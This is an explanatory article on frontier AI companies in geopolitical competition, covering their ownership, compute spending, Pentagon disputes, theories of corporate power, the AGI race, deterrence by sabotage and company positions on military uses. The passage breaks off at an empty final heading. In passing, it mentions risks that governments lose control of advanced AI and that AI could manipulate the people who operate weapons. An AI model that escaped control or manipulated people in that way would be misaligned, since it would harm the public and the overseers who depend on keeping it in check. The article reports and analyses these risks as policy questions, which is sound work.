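# Frontier AI companies in geopolitical competition and national security

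## What frontier AI companies are and why governments depend on them

Frontier AI companies develop AI models that are among the most capable in the world. In late 2026, the companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Europe's main contender, Mistral AI of France, trails them. All of these are businesses rather than government laboratories, which is unusual for a technology with obvious military uses. A state that wants the best models therefore has to negotiate with a business.

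An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images and code through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Most leading companies keep their weights secret and give customers access to the model over the internet, so they can refuse customers or cut them off. A developer that publishes its weights, making them "open weights", gives up that control, and anyone with enough skill can then remove the safeguards. Training and running a model require computing capacity, which consists of specialised chips, data centres and electricity. Developers can catch up more cheaply through distillation, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating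 Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) describes as using one model's outputs to help train another.

A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may and may not do with its models, and it matters a great deal when the customer is a military. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a less demanding definition, requiring only human-level performance "across a wide range of cognitive tasks".

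### The companies and their owners

| Company | Home | Who owns or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | A non-profit foundation controls it; Microsoft and SoftBank are among the large shareholders |
| Anthropic | United States | Listed since November 2026; the founders hold most of the general votes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | Alphabet, Google's listed parent |
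| Meta | United States | Listed; the social media business pays for the AI work |
| xAI | United States | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed since June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, set it up and funded it |
| Alibaba | China | Listed e-commerce and cloud company |
| Mistral AI | France | Private investors, among them ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines |

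The group of leading companies is fairly stable, but their order changes every few weeks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a developer site's roundup of the vendors' announcements. Customers cannot download any of these models. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when set to maximum effort, and that the top models tied at 62 points one setting lower. If that is right, a government that falls out with one American supplier can find a model of similar general ability at another, though the index does not measure how long it takes to get a replacement working on a classified network.

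Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's ownership than of any other frontier AI company's because it had to publish a prospectus. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, but a single special share gives their holding company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust of people with no financial stake elects most of the board. It is unclear how much the trust restrains anyone, as thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the rules as letting the founders and employees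 together overrule it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns.

Amazon will hold 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent, both in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. So neither of the two biggest corporate backers can direct the company through its shares. A government could not do so by buying stock on the market either, and would have to use contracts, orders or the courts.

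OpenAI remains private. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any listing until 2027, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was $10 billion, according to one unnamed source in the same report. Anthropic took in $17 billion over those three months, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so these figures show only roughly how far apart they are.

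Revenue figures for private companies can be unreliable. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) near $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to about $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026). Revenue has clearly grown over the longer term. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined revenue rate tripled in 2024 and then more than quadrupled in 2025.

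### What the companies control

Most of the money goes on computing capacity. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, more than half of its $34.5 billion operating costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Roughly half of that falls due before the end of 2030.

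Other companies own much of this capacity. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, and must pay whether or not it uses the machines, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by thezvi. Google is Anthropic's shareholder, its supplier and, with its own Gemini models, its rival. CNAS warns that such circular financing may deepen the existing concentration in infrastructure and models, and that a provider that becomes too big to fail would erode the government's power to protect its own security interests. CNAS also cautions that a fragmented market would make it harder for officials to control who gets access to dangerous capabilities.

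Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest builders. They spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, though most of the quarter's spending went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. Three of the four spent more cash than they brought in that quarter. A government that relies on these suppliers therefore also depends on their investors' willingness to tolerate such spending.

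Computing power and model development are just as concentrated geographically. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the combined power of linked AI chips, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal also reports that forty notable American models were released in 2024, compared with fifteen Chinese and three European. Both sets of figures are old for this field, and they show where the machines and models are without measuring what a government can do with them.

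People are scarcer than money in frontier AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year. Governments can offer little on a civil service pay scale to compete with an employer like that.

These people also know things that officials do not. Segal argues that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch a government unprepared. This is a judgement, but Anthropic's Mythos model is a good example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from general release. The company ran the tests, published the finding and chose the remedy. According to TecAdmin, the model's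 November successor, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic limits it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. In most other fields, a licensing authority would decide which organisations may hold such a tool.

### Why states buy instead of building

European academics had the first ideas about nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb in the Manhattan Project, and private firms came in only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to civilian power stations. CNAS uses this history to show that AI is unusual, because companies lead at the early stage, while its capabilities and dangers are still being discovered, and so commercial incentives shape what gets built.

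Money is a large part of why governments depend on frontier AI companies. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), uses different years, and includes private investment in much besides research. But a ratio of more than thirty to one would still be large after considerable adjustment, and Anthropic's computing bill for nine months of 2026 was nearly six times the federal figure. Segal also cites OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country, though they have an interest in saying so and are offering a judgement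 rather than a measured total.

Still, the United States could find tens of billions of dollars for a state laboratory. The harder problem is that the laboratory would have only one customer. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over the past year, and it can spread the cost of a new model across them. Its prices are also falling, with Fable 5.2 costing a fifth less per unit of text than the previous version. A public project would start behind in a field where the leaders replace their best models every few months, and it would bear the whole cost of catching up. Buying is cheaper in any single year, even if many years of buying leave the state without the staff or machines to build its own models.

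States with less money face a more awkward choice. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf countries talk of AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models, but Segal is unsure whether this is realistic. Open weights offer a partial solution, because a ministry can run a published model on its own computers and no supplier can switch it off. But none of the flagship models that the American companies released in November are available this way.

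The dependence is uneven, since governments are minor customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is worth at most $200 million, a little over 1 per cent of the company's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Anthropic can afford to lose that money, but governments may still have strong leverage over it as regulators. It would find it harder to do without chips, data-centre permits, or the goodwill of the authorities that regulate its exports. CNAS counts export controls and conditions on infrastructure approvals among Washington's strongest sources of leverage.

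### From Project Maven to the agreements of 2025

The companies did not always want defence work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other developers later wrote similar limits into their usage policies, then began to loosen them. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through the software firm Palantir. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial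 tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Within months the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts on security grounds.

That quarrel raises the question of whether these companies are strategic actors in their own right or large contractors with unusual products. Scholars have theories about this and the companies have published their own views, but contracts, court rulings and government orders are better evidence because they date from moments when a company and a state wanted different things and one had to give way. A more technical question is what advanced AI can and cannot do in simulating and forecasting conflict. Researchers can test models in invented crises, though these are a poor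 substitute for real ones, or score their predictions against events. A third question is who should decide how a state uses a private company's model in national security. Facts about money, chips and legal powers narrow the possible answers, but choosing among them depends on arguments about law and accountability, and on the results of arrangements governments have already tried.

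## Theories of AI companies as powers in state rivalry

Scholars disagree about the role frontier AI companies play in international politics. Ian Bremmer, founder of the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks the largest technology companies have become powers in their own right. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman treat companies mainly as tools that one state can use against another. Other writers describe a continuing bargain in which companies and states need each other, and which side is stronger depends on the issue. Real events support each view, so it helps to define power before comparing them. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. By that standard, the informative cases are those where a company and a government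 want different things, since a military sale that both want is poor evidence of which side is stronger.

### Companies as sovereigns

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), Bremmer argued that a handful of very large technology companies now had enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. He called the emerging order "technopolar", on the model of "bipolar" for the Cold War. His early evidence came largely from social media and cloud computing. For example, platforms acted against Donald Trump after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol without any government telling them to. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had made control of territory the basis of international relations. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) argued that technology companies set rules in the digital spaces they created, much as governments do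 over physical territory. An AI company's usage policy that binds an army would be a rule of this kind.

Bremmer's best-known example is SpaceX's role in the war in Ukraine. In 2022 the company sent Starlink satellite terminals to Ukraine and kept the country online during the Russian invasion. Months later Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces, and he refused for fear of escalation. Bremmer adds in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. This is good evidence that a company can overrule a weaker state that depends on it. It is less good as evidence that a company can defy its own government, because Bremmer reports that the Pentagon failed to persuade Musk, not that Washington ordered him to do anything.

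AI seemed to strengthen the thesis. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Suleyman argued that AI would shift the balance of power between states and the companies building it. Bremmer reasons that only a few companies have the data, computing capacity and talent needed, and that rules written for today's models would be out of date before they took effect.

By 2025 Bremmer had revised his view. He argued that governments had regained influence through export bans, blacklists and subsidies, and that companies close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir, were doing better than those that relied on open markets, such as Apple. In his view, new technologies could no longer grow without state support, so technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were trying to capture it. Musk, for instance, spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024.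 Bremmer now describes a technopolar United States facing a China whose companies serve the Communist Party.

The revision makes the thesis more realistic but harder to test. If a company gets the decision it wants by winning over officials, the state still formally makes that decision, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company captured the state or was recruited by it.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, rejected the idea in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022). He cited a TikTok insider's claim that China's government would rather see the company die than let an American buyer have its algorithms. He also noted that the US government imposed chip restrictions even though they hurt Apple and Intel, and that Elon Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and then had little choice but to accept the European Union's rules for it. Drezner granted that large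 companies have some independent effect, but recalled that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made a similar case about multinationals half a century earlier, and that decades of research then showed that world politics had not been transformed.

Later events have weakened some of his evidence. He cited Meta's collapsing share price as a sign that corporate power is fleeting, although Meta is now one of the four largest builders of data centres. But his examples of states overriding companies do not depend on share prices, and Bremmer has since conceded the point about China.

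### Companies as levers

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks, made up of nodes such as banks or computers and the ties between them, grow lopsided. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and those running central nodes learn faster because they handle more traffic. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic and are hard to leave unless many others leave too. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, and states later find another use for them.

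A state that can compel a network hub to cooperate can collect the information passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut a rival off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. For both, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let officials compel it.

Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. In 1977 it linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. If they agreed, the United States and its allies could both monitor this traffic and shut adversaries out of it. On the internet, Washington could legally obtain data from the companies at the hubs, but it had no institutions for requiring them to cut other states off. Farrell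 and Newman therefore expected the United States to use the internet to watch other states but not to exclude them.

The obvious candidates for hubs in AI are advanced chips, cloud computing and the best closed models, and American law applies to a large share of all three. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes how the administration directed Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Washington therefore had the kind of power to exclude over AI models that it had lacked over the internet in 2019. According to Prospect, the government dropped the restrictions in less than three weeks, and the episode gave an argument to every adviser who wants their country to build its own AI.

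Models are less clearly hubs. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that many suppliers sell and that need no network for delivery. A customer who loses one company's model can often buy a similar one elsewhere or run an open-weight model. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes a dominant view in which every state except the United States and China depends structurally on one or both, and calls this the "N-2 problem". But dependence does not always create a chokepoint. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model may need China for the next version, but Beijing cannot take away the version the ministry has. Chips fit the theory better, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and customers must keep buying them.

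Keohane and Nye's older objection is that dependence is mutual and that rivals eventually fill the gaps in a network. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs are self-reinforcing in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change later. Theory cannot settle how long this period lasts for AI, which determines how often a state can exploit its control of a hub before the tactic stops working. Farrell and Newman have also become uneasy about the popularity of their idea. "The Chokepoint Trap", a November 2026 essay they wrote with Yeling Tan and listed in Farrell's *Public Writing*, complains that policymakers who used to ignore chokepoints now have trouble seeing anything else.

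The account also barely covers hub owners that pursue their own aims. Segal notes that AI companies could themselves cut weaker states off from data, computing capacity or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition as "an actor" exploiting its position in a network for bargaining advantage, which could include a company. A company that used a chokepoint for its own ends would fit Farrell and Newman's mechanism and support Bremmer's conclusion.

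### A bargain that shifts by issue

Singh and Reuel object to treating states and companies as opponents in a single contest. States can strengthen AI companies with subsidies, access to chips and protection from antitrust law, or weaken them with fines, export controls and threats to their electricity supply. Companies can strengthen states through surveillance tools, weapons and economic growth, or weaken them by resisting orders, moving abroad or keeping technical details secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The same company can do several of these things in one year. Singh and Reuel admit that it is often unclear whether companies undermine states on purpose or as a side effect. This is a large gap in judging whether companies are strategic actors, because a strategy requires intent.

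In *Non-State Entities and National Security* (2026), David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, suggests why today's technology companies may resist the US government more than traditional defence contractors did. Those contractors sold mostly to the US government and approved foreign militaries, so their interests tended to match the government's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rely on civilian and foreign customers and can afford to refuse. They also find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what the customer does, because they provide a continuing service rather than delivering a tank or an aircraft. And the law binds them less tightly than it bound AT&T, the telephone company that Washington regulated as a monopoly for much of the twentieth century. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Microsoft's blocking of Israeli surveillance in Gaza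 are two results of these differences.

States have pushed back. Britain's procurement rules now focus on support for the whole life of a product. Pentagon policy now requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", regardless of the supplier's own usage policy. The US government has also reportedly taken revenue shares and equity stakes in important companies. Kris sees no reason to expect company power and state power to cancel each other out, and worries that a state that dominates these companies also gains control over news, markets and private life.

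The bargaining account predicts that the side with the better alternatives will win each dispute. Anthropic could do without its Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon had other suppliers of similar models, so neither should have been able to force the other to give in through the contract alone. American companies have no alternative to American export law, so the state should win disputes over it. The prediction can be tested only if someone records each side's alternatives before the dispute ends. Otherwise, any outcome can be explained afterward as a shift in power toward the winner.

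### Whether the first state with AGI wins

All of this concerns fairly ordinary stakes: contracts, market access, a few weeks without a model. The stakes would be far higher if the first state to obtain AGI could dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Its main steps were:

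1. Computing power and algorithms were improving so steadily that AGI by 2027 was plausible.
2. Many copies of such a system could automate AI research, compress a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
3. Superintelligence would speed up weapons research too, so a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in military technology.
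4. China could catch up by stealing secrets from poorly guarded American companies, so the US government would have to secure the work and eventually take charge of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has drawn a related policy from similar premises, a coalition of democracies that stays ahead.

Each step can fail separately. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier companies expect superintelligence within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size. Other researchers are more sceptical, and unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. The most detailed objection is to the step from intelligence to military dominance. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert papers commissioned and published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University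 of Pennsylvania.

James Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming first strike is immensely complex, and nobody can test one in the real world. The defender can move its weapons at random, use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. A perfect shield against nuclear attack faces similar problems. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to build biological or chemical weapons or to run campaigns of mass subversion.

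Aschenbrenner had anticipated the nuclear objection, suggesting that superintelligence might find hidden submarines and disable an arsenal before anyone could fire it. Fearon has the stronger argument, because an attacker would need near certainty when a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities, and greater intelligence does not remove the need for a test. But Fearon's argument does not rule out the weaker claim that a state far ahead in wealth, science and conventional arms could extract a great deal from its rivals without invading them. People sometimes disagree about whether AGI would be "decisive" because they are using the word for different claims.

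The first company to build AGI would also not automatically make its state the first to have it. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over, a step close to nationalisation. Without that, an American company's lead becomes an American lead only if the company lets officials use the system as they wish, or if the state can force it to. Theft, distillation and departing staff also erode leads, and the order of the leading companies changes within weeks.

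In the RAND and Perry World House volume, contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can misjudge one another's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the race itself is the danger because rivals cut corners on safety and security, which he says is already happening in commercial AI. The volume's editors think the crux is whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. It probably does, because companies already keep their methods secret from commercial rivals, and a government that believed a decisive advantage was possible would have even more to hide.

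### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) starts from the decisive-advantage premise but reaches a different conclusion. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state racing for superintelligence would provoke its rivals into stopping it. The state might dominate the others if it succeeded and endanger them if it lost control of its system, so they would have reason to act early. Their options range from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.

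Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and claimed it already described relations between the AI powers. They wanted governments to stabilise it by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. They also proposed keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically.

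The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that is hard to miss, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it finishes. Rivals must know how close the project is, be able to disrupt it for long enough to matter, and believe that the victim will accept the damage instead of escalating.

Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, analyses how a state could avert such attacks. It can harden and conceal its facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals through transparency and shared technology. Hardening and concealment work against MAIM because they leave rivals unsure what to hit. A threat to retaliate is credible only if the state can identify the attacker. Everyone would notice a missile strike, but the state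 might never prove who corrupted a training run or assassinated a researcher.

Mueller's more troubling point is that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government could attack a data centre because it believed otherwise. Brundage gives a similar warning about a state that believes its deterrent is about to fail. These arguments make the sabotage predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* more plausible, but they also make it a less attractive basis for stability, because states would decide whether to attack using intelligence estimates of something nobody has seen before.

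A defender can reply that sabotage only has to delay a project and that deterrence has often worked despite vague thresholds. That is reasonable for small acts of disruption but much less reassuring for strikes on the territory of a nuclear power, where a wrong guess about the threshold could start a war.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look into economic and military secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to sell to governments at a premium and to avoid losing markets. They would help make a security regime alongside states, as Bremmer might expect,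 but they would have joined for access to markets that states control.

### Telling the accounts apart

Analysts interpret the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon differently. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) presents it as a measure of how far the Trump administration will go to make technology companies comply. Kris uses it to illustrate both companies limiting states and states dominating companies, while Segal treats it as proof that no stable balance exists. Every account described here is compatible with the company refusing and the state punishing it, so those events do little to decide between the accounts, and the outcome matters more.

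| Claim | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies are powers in their own right | A company's own government orders it to do something it has publicly refused to do, and the company gives way at little cost to the government |
| Companies are levers for states | A company openly defies a lawful order to cut off or monitor a foreign rival and suffers no serious penalty, or the rival replaces the service within months |
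| Power follows each side's alternatives, issue by issue | The same side wins on contracts, exports and procurement alike, including where the other side had better alternatives |
| The first state with AGI gains a decisive advantage | A state has AGI well before its rivals and they can still deter it and refuse its demands |
| Rivals would sabotage a state close to superintelligence | A rival detects such a project, believes it is near success, has the means to disrupt it and leaves it alone |

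The first three observations can come from recent history. The last two depend on systems that may not exist yet, so anyone who holds those views can respond to contrary evidence by saying that the threshold is still ahead. Some of their premises can be tested sooner: how long a lead lasts, whether a government can command the company that holds it, and whether advanced models are good at planning or predicting a conflict. Deductive argument cannot settle these questions or show what a particular government would risk to stop a rival, which the government itself may not know until it has to choose.

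## What the companies say about their own place in national security

Frontier AI companies write a great deal about national security, in essays by their chief executives, submissions to government consultations, congressional testimony and lists of principles. They write to persuade officials, customers, investors and their own staff, so these documents are better evidence of how a company wants to look than of what it will do. A position means more if the company keeps to it even when doing so hurts the company. The leading American companies use much of the same language, especially the words "democracy" and "China", but they want different things from the US government.

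### Whether democracies must lead

Anthropic's chief executive has made the most detailed case that they must. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, starts from what he calls "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

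1. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI could run the surveillance, propaganda and armed drones without them.
2. A state whose military controlled such a system could outwit every state that had nothing comparable.
3. Countermeasures would work only if the defender had comparable AI, so safety depends on a balance of power in AI itself.
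4. Each generation of models helps to build the next, so whoever leads may pull away for good.

Amodei concludes that the United States and its democratic allies should develop powerful AI first and contain the autocracies. He also argues that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries.

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind in AI. AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Fearon's objection applies to Amodei too, though Amodei says only that he is not confident deterrence would hold. Amodei also suggests that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment for retaliation, which Fearon's argument does not address.

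Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That last question is awkward for Amodei because he lists loss of control first among the risks.

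OpenAI uses similar language but ties it more closely to the United States. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said that "democratic AI" rests on free markets, freedom for developers and users, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens. In a paper on its OpenAI for Countries programme, it says it wants a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", which would presumably exclude French or Indian models, with the most advanced infrastructure staying in America.

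Google adopted the same view in February 2025, when it announced the end of its weapons pledge and wrote in that post that democracies should lead in AI. Meta holds a version of this view, arguing that American open-weight models should become the world's standard. xAI has published much less on the subject.

### Whether to sell chips to China

Amodei opposes selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He calls withholding them perhaps the most important single action available, because China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. He has held this view for some time, and in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk he discussed how to update export controls after DeepSeek's R1 model. In written testimony to Congress that June, his co-founder Jack Clark (2025) went further, recommending export restrictions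 on certain model weights as well as tighter controls on computing.

In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens the controls and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up or overtake. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing output will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Chinese models nevertheless remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented computing in foreign data centres and distillation.

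Anthropic's argument for chip export controls may well be right, but it is hard to test. Supporters can treat Chinese models falling behind as evidence that the controls work, and Chinese models keeping up as a reason to tighten them. The controls also cost Anthropic little directly, because it sells no chips and competes with the Chinese developers that need them. A restriction on publishing model weights would mainly affect companies that publish them, such as Meta, and would not affect Anthropic's business.

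The other companies' positions also follow their business interests fairly closely. OpenAI's 2025 submission asked for an export control strategy covering American AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which would have the government promote OpenAI's products abroad as well as control their export. Google, which rents out computing worldwide, complained in its submission that some of the Biden administration's export rules burdened American cloud providers too heavily. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that China could steal models even if companies kept them closed. Musk, whose car company Tesla relies on a factory in Shanghai, has not campaigned for chip controls as Amodei has.

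### Which military uses they refuse

OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 are the most specific policy any of the five companies has published on the subject. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, any use that evades the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions or the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". It does not rule out intelligence work or offensive military operations, because it thinks the line between offence and defence depends too much on context.

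The definitions leave a good deal of room. "Appropriate human judgment" requires people to make an informed decision about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. The system may then act within those bounds without a person approving each action. Software that helps choose targets gets extra scrutiny but is not excluded. The surveillance ban covers a government's own population and others within its jurisdiction, so only the more general principles protect people abroad. Because the ban applies to "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, a new law authorising more surveillance could narrow it.

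Amodei, by contrast, thinks existing law is inadequate. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and warns that the US Constitution would probably let the government record every public conversation. Until recently nobody could have sifted that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He therefore wants new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, as amended in March 2026, addresses part of this gap by barring domestic surveillance through purchased personal data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

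Amodei is less absolute about fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that democracies may need them, but fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

OpenAI's policy is also looser than its best-known contract. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among the restrictions in the Pentagon agreement, but the company's principles would allow such a weapon with appropriate human authorisation. OpenAI calls the two consistent, and they are in the sense that a contract can be stricter than a policy, but another customer could negotiate for the looser terms. OpenAI expects its decisions to accumulate like case law but promises to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders may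 never learn how it applied the word "appropriate" to a real targeting system.

Anthropic's partnerships also complicate its position. The Decoder reported that critics of Amodei's essay pointed to the company's Pentagon contract and its work with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic has a firm rule against domestic surveillance but works closely with a company that supplies it, though this does not establish that Claude does any of the tracking.

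The remaining three companies rule out fewer national security uses. Google has replaced its ban on weapons with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law. Meta is helping the arms company Anduril build headsets for soldiers, and in 2025 xAI began selling a version of its Grok model to government departments.

### Who should make the rules

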